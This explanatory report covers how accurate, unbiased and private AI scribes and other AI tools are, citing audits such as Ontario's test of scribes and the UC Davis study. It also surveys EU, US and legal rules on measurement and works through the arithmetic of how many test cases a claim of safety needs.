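Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, tested AI scribes before approving 20 of them for clinics. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), every vendor received the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes. All 20 approved tools made errors:

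- Nine fabricated information, such as a statement that there were "no masses found" when nobody had discussed it.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

These are shares of tools, not of notes. If all 20 tools were equally likely to fabricate something, and nine did so at least once in two attempts, the rate per note would be

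$$1 - \sqrt{1 - 0.45} \approx 26\%$$

That is a rough figure from two recordings. It may make the tools look better than they are, because the vendors produced the notes unobserved on their own premises and could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. They did have to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes.

Accuracy made up 4% of a vendor's score, while having a presence in Ontario made up 30%. A tool could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025, so current versions may do better.

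When reporters asked about the audit, the minister responsible said that doctors make the final decisions, according to CP24 (2026). The auditor had found that the software didn't require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note, and recommended making this confirmation mandatory.

Taylor and colleagues' study at UC Davis used real visits. The physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it:

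| Type of error | Notes affected, of 356 | Notes with an error rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained an error in one of the two most serious grades. One note included an incorrect instruction for the patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. In a milder case, the scribe recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. The 31 physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes during the two-month pilot. If the rated notes were typical, about 400 of those notes contained a potentially serious error before editing.

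Hallucinations caused more serious errors than omissions in the UC Davis audit, whereas omissions caused over three times as many major errors as hallucinations in Asgari and colleagues' controlled test. The review methods may explain the difference. Asgari and colleagues' reviewers compared notes with full transcripts, while the UC Davis physicians relied mainly on memory, typically about four hours after the visit. A doctor working from memory will notice a false statement more easily than the omission of a detail she has forgotten.

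Taylor and colleagues also obtained editing data from the vendor for 960 notes. Physicians left 14.9% of them unedited, which was not necessarily careless, since two thirds of the rated notes had no reported errors. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. A physician who changes little may be receiving good drafts or missing errors, and the editing data don't show which.

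### What counts as a better note

The rate of serious errors in AI-drafted notes is hard to judge without knowing how often doctors make such errors when they write notes themselves. If, for example, 5% of AI-drafted notes and 8% of ordinary notes contained a serious error, the scribe would make care safer. The UC Davis study had no comparison group. Its physicians volunteered and rated their own notes, and people who are enthusiastic about the tool may rate its notes more leniently.

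Lukac and colleagues compared two AI scribes with usual documentation. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, reports some improvement in measures of burnout, but the scribes continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies. A hospital could reasonably accept some extra errors to make its doctors less exhausted, but only if it knows how many errors the scribes add.

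Self-reported audits tend to be more reassuring than tests by outsiders. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, doctors at one medical group checked a random selection of their own notes and found that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent. As in laboratory tests, the results also depend on how hallucination is defined. *Beyond human ears*, a review, notes that some studies count omissions as hallucinations and others count only false facts.

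### From invented speech to wrong summaries

Early concern about these tools focused on the transcript. In 2024, Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the audio clips they tested. Nearly two fifths of the inventions were harmful, such as references to violence that nobody had mentioned. Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder, whose speech contains longer pauses. The researchers tested versions from 2023, so the 1% rate may not apply to current ones.

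Today's scribes also summarize what they hear, so their notes can be wrong even when the transcript is perfect. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a mock consultation from Fox and colleagues' audit in which the clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace. The note recorded the thumb splint as applied. A hospital that tests only speech recognition would miss this kind of error.

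AI scribes still make transcription errors. In August 2026, Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, found that scribes had recorded wrong drug names and diagnoses in National Health Service records (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six tools for primary care. The tools transcribed most conversations accurately, but none consistently produced error-free transcripts or notes.

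### Social care records

Social workers in Britain use AI transcription tools to record meetings with the people they support. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities for a study it published in February 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that many welcomed the time saved, but the institute called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch".

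CARE (2026) mentions errors that include false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records, and says that 85 local authorities use such tools. A false warning could change how a council treats a family, and a later social worker may have no recording to check it against. The study relied on interviews, so it can't show how often false warnings occur.

The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that social workers take full responsibility for the tools but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are. Two colleagues in the same office may therefore check similar drafts with very different levels of care.

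### Consultancy and government documents

Invented sources have also appeared in documents from organizations with large staffs and formal review. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) reported that AI hallucinations had been found throughout a report on AI by KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms. The same month, *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) described five cases in which AI-generated text or citations had embarrassed governments. Zhao and colleagues also cite news coverage of fake citations in a prominent US government report on children's health.

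These cases show that a well-known name on a document does not guarantee that anyone checked the sources. Like court records, they do not show how often errors occur.

A fake source also doesn't prove that AI wrote the passage. The *Lancet* audit, as quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers) as other possible causes. An auditor of millions of papers can subtract the rate of fake sources from before ChatGPT, but a single report has no such baseline. Proof would usually require an admission, a draft history or a record of the prompts.

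### Evidence of bias in daily use

There is much less field evidence of bias than of false statements. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers. It also reports Rickman's finding that Gemma left more out of summaries about women than about men, but Rickman generated those summaries for the study, so the finding doesn't show that any council's tool has the same bias.

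Ontario's process for buying AI scribes could have produced evidence about bias, but Supply Ontario only asked vendors to describe how they control it and didn't ask for test results. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that a scribe may misunderstand patients with certain accents and so write less accurate notes for them. An auditor looking for this bias in use would have to compare recordings with notes and check whether the notes contain more errors for patients who speak in certain ways.

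### Privacy incidents

The Auditor General of Ontario also describes a hospital privacy breach from September 2024. A former staff member's AI transcription tool, which the hospital had not approved, recorded a meeting where staff discussed patients. It then automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. To prevent this contextual leakage, the hospital needed to control which software could join its meetings and who received the notes.

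The auditor also found that Ontario's civil servants visited 400 AI websites between April and August 2025, and that Microsoft's security software rated 244 of them unsafe. The government's approved chatbot accounted for only 6% of staff use of popular AI chatbots. Nothing stopped staff from accidentally uploading residents' personal information to the other sites, though the audit doesn't establish that anyone did.

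Such uploads could also cause training-data leakage. If a civil servant pastes a resident's file into a chatbot whose operator trains on conversations, a later model might memorize it. Researchers have extracted training text from commercial chatbots in deliberate attacks, but a leak during ordinary use would be hard to recognize. Someone who sees a stranger's medical details in an answer can't tell whether the model memorized them or retrieved them from the web or a connected file. The operator could investigate by searching its training data and logs, which outside auditors rarely see.

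## What laws and professional rules require to be measured

Laws and professional rules require few measurements of hallucination, bias or privacy leakage, and they rarely set a threshold that a model must meet. Researchers and auditors mostly choose what to measure.

### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Credit scoring counts as one of those services. AI in medical devices is also high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside assessor.

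The accuracy rule, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces, requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". Developers must declare that level and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use. The rule sets no minimum and lets the developer choose the metric. The developer of a medical scribe could, for example, declare its accuracy per sentence, which looks far better than its accuracy per note.

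Technical standards are supposed to specify the details. When Spain's AI agency, AESIA, wrote its *Robustness guideline*, the standard on accuracy was still under development. Such delays are one reason *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

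Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the rules unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool first sold in November 2027 without it ever having to meet the accuracy rule. Replacing a system's underlying model may end its exemption, if that counts as a significant change.

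Legal research software is mostly outside the Act's high-risk category, which covers AI that helps courts research and interpret the law but not the same software used in a law firm.

### Medical tools in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized more than 1,500 medical devices with an AI component. None uses generative AI, which writes text or creates images, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

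The FDA has not decided what evidence it will want for such devices. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends what developers of AI devices should submit but is nonbinding. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, also sets no requirements, according to its web page.

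The paper's main idea is to assess a device somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. The developer would first test the device on benchmarks of clinical knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm the results with clinical evidence, for example by running the device in a working clinic without letting its output affect patient care. A riskier device would need stronger evidence.

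The FDA is asking for advice on how many cases such tests should include. Lenz (2026) adds in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper doesn't discuss how developers should work out what counts as a passing result, which she thinks should arguably have come first.

Many clinical tools never reach this process. A 2016 law excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, the software must meet several conditions, including letting clinicians review the basis for a recommendation themselves so that they don't rely primarily on it. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed another condition. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency generally won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when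 only one option is clinically appropriate.

The exclusion relies on a kind of review that can easily fail, as it often did for the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study when a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

General chatbots are also outside FDA review, although people use them for medical questions. An AI scribe that only drafts notes can fall outside both the US and EU systems, because it may count as administrative software in the United States and is high-risk in the EU only if it is a medical device that needs outside approval. Most of the scribes approved in Ontario recorded the wrong drug when tested, an error that can harm a patient whatever the scribe's legal category.

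### A lawyer's duty to verify

In July 2024 the American Bar Association explained in Formal Opinion 512 how its model rules of conduct apply to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's limits, and how thoroughly they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules.

In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarize many long contracts. She may not have to read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. This is sensible, but the opinion doesn't specify how many contracts she should check. If she checks 50 and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 5.8%.

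Lawyers cannot rely on such sampling for court filings. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules to require verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Even a legal database can mislead a lawyer checking a case. When the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of the invented cases to his ruling, Westlaw and Lexis at first imported its full text and added links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed the text within days and now put warnings on rulings that discuss fake citations.

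Under Opinion 512, a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from its users' inputs, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. The opinion doesn't require lawyers to measure privacy leakage.

### The four-fifths comparison

US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths comparison in 1978 as a rough screen for discrimination in hiring. It divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a model recommends 30% of men and 21% of women for interview, the ratio is

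$$\frac{0.21}{0.30} = 0.70$$

Under the 1978 guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disproportionately excludes one group. The employer can defend the method by showing that it measures something the job requires. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it did not remove workers' right to sue.

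New York City's audit law for hiring tools, Local Law 144, uses the same ratio. The law, enforced since July 2023, bans using an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.70 can comply by publishing that figure, though it may face a claim under other discrimination laws.

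Few employers appear to publish their audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked for audits by 391 employers and found 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the rest were not necessarily breaking it. But in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

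A tool can pass the four-fifths comparison and still treat people unequally. Suppose 30% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants are qualified, and the tool selects 30% of each group for interviews, all of them qualified. The ratio of the selection rates is 1.00, but every qualified man gets an interview while a quarter of the qualified women don't.

The threshold is also lenient when most applicants pass. If a screening test passes 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.84, yet the second group fails four times as often.

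The ratio of selection rates can mislead in both small and large samples. With 100 men and 100 women, selection rates of 30% and 21% give a failing ratio of 0.70, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. With 10,000 of each, rates of 30% and 27% give a passing ratio of 0.90, but 300 fewer women than men are selected, which is very unlikely to arise by chance.

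In New York City, auditors of tools that score candidates compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If half of each group does, the ratio of those shares is 1.00, even if the employer interviews only the top ten candidates and all ten come from one group. A counterfactual audit would test more directly whether the tool treats applicants who differ only in group the same way, but the city doesn't require one.

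In the EU, developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for bias, again without a required ratio. Auditors can't compare ethnic groups unless they know who belongs to which, and European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. An exception for bias testing had covered only developers of high-risk systems, so the 2026 amendments extended it to the organizations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI. The exception applies only where the data are strictly necessary.

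### When a trained model counts as anonymous

European data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information. If a model trained on patients' records is anonymous, a hospital can share it without treating it as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted an opinion in December 2024 on when an AI model can be considered anonymous (Opinion 28/2024).

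The Board concluded that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself, and an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether deliberately or not. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board lists several kinds of attack that developers can test for, including membership inference and the reproduction of training data. It also treats differential privacy as relevant evidence.

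The Board gives no number for "insignificant", so the test results still need interpretation. Cooper and colleagues found that a model would almost never produce some memorized passages, and nobody is reasonably likely to extract those. The models fine-tuned on Yale's inpatient records are harder to judge, because a regulator would have to decide how likely someone who has the opening of a record is to try to extract the rest.

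Membership inference is harder to fit into the Board's test. Hayes and colleagues could identify many training records they had no realistic way of extracting. Knowing that a record was in the training data might reveal nothing private if the model was trained on news articles, but membership in a specialist clinic's data can itself be medical information. Passing an extraction test therefore wouldn't make that clinic's model anonymous.

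The Board expects developers to document why their model is anonymous. If the documents don't show that it is, a regulator may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. This standard is hard to meet because a failed attack shows only that one method didn't work.

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a more permissive view in July 2024. It argued that a language model stores no personal data, because it contains only numerical relationships between fragments of words, and that privacy law applies to what the model produces. But a model can reproduce a particular person's record from those numbers.

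Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases, where they had to decide whether a model contains copies of works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs, because simple prompts could make them reproduce the words. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. The rulings differed partly because the Munich court had recognizable lyrics as evidence. Both were first-instance rulings on copyright, so they don't settle when a model contains personal data, but under the Munich court's reasoning a successful extraction test would be strong evidence that it does.

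### How many cases a claim of safety needs

None of these rules specifies how many cases a developer must test. Suppose a model has a true error rate of *p* and a tester checks *n* independent cases. The chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

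The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. To show that an error rate is below 0.1%, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 cases with no errors. If one error turns up, the tester needs about 4,700 cases.

Few published tests are that large. The last column of the table below gives the best result that each test's size would have allowed. The actual results were worse because the tests found errors.

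| Test | Cases | Highest plausible error rate if none had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario's test of AI scribes | 2 notes per tool | 78% |
| Magesh and colleagues | About 200 questions per product | 1.5% |
| Omar and colleagues (planted details) | 300 patient cases | 1.0% |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes | 0.8% |
| Fan and colleagues | At most 1,500 claims per subject | 0.2% |

(For two notes the approximation fails, so the 78% comes from the exact formula.)

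The last figure is too favourable, because the 1,500 claims came from only 100 conversations and models repeated their own mistakes. If each conversation counted as one case, the limit would be 3%.

Showing that a tool is unsafe takes far fewer cases than showing that it is safe. If 10% of an AI scribe's notes contain an error, a hospital that checks 30 notes has a 96% chance of finding at least one. Small tests are therefore worth doing, but one that finds no errors may easily have missed rare ones.

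A separate claim about a small group requires a sample drawn from that group. A random sample of 3,000 patients would include only about 60 from a group that makes up 2% of the population, and even if none of those 60 had errors, an error rate of 5% would still be plausible. Measuring bias also requires large samples. An auditor needs about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between selection rates of 30% and 27%.

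Checking 3,000 notes at five minutes each would take 250 hours. A company that sells to hundreds of hospitals could manage that, but a small clinic could not, and a new version of the model may require another test. This is a good reason to share the work, and the FDA is considering whether independent organizations could run benchmarks and maintain the test data.

### Testing before use or liability after harm

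A government can require developers to test a model before anyone uses it, or let them sell the model and make them pay for any harm it causes. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, because it lets companies find the cheapest precautions. But it works badly when companies can't afford to pay for the harm or victims are unlikely to sue.

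Suppose a privacy leak causes $100,000 of harm and a company could prevent it for $20,000. If the victim always won compensation, the company would pay for prevention. If only one victim in ten traced the leak, the company's expected cost would be $10,000, so doing nothing would be cheaper. Bias is just as hard for its victims to trace, so it also leaves companies with too little financial reason to prevent it.

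The main argument against mandatory testing is that it delays useful tools and may test the wrong thing. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Delay would have deprived patients at Penda Health's clinics of the better diagnoses and treatment plans that experts saw with AI Consult, but it took a trial to establish that benefit.

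The FDA has suggested accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for monitoring afterwards. Daily use quickly supplies thousands of cases, which no developer could easily collect in advance. This compromise works only if someone checks a sample of those cases and the agency acts on the results. Lenz says that in her experience the FDA has been reluctant to accept it for other devices.

Liability rules must also settle who pays. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their products. That argument is persuasive for errors that appear wherever the product is used, but less so when a clinic uses a tool for a purpose its maker never tested or gives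 doctors no time to read the tool's drafts.

The EU is extending liability as well as requiring tests. Its new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient won't have to prove that the developer was negligent, and courts can order companies to disclose evidence. The directive compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, but discrimination and privacy breaches don't by themselves create a claim. It will therefore give developers a stronger reason to prevent a wrong dose than a biased recommendation or a leaked diagnosis.

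Mandatory measurement is most valuable for bias and leakage, because victims can rarely discover either themselves. New York's experience suggests that the requirement must be enforced and that a bad result must have consequences. For errors that a patient or client can trace, mandatory measurement and lawsuits can reinforce each other. If a developer has to declare an accuracy figure before selling a product, an injured patient's lawyer can later ask how many cases the figure was based on.
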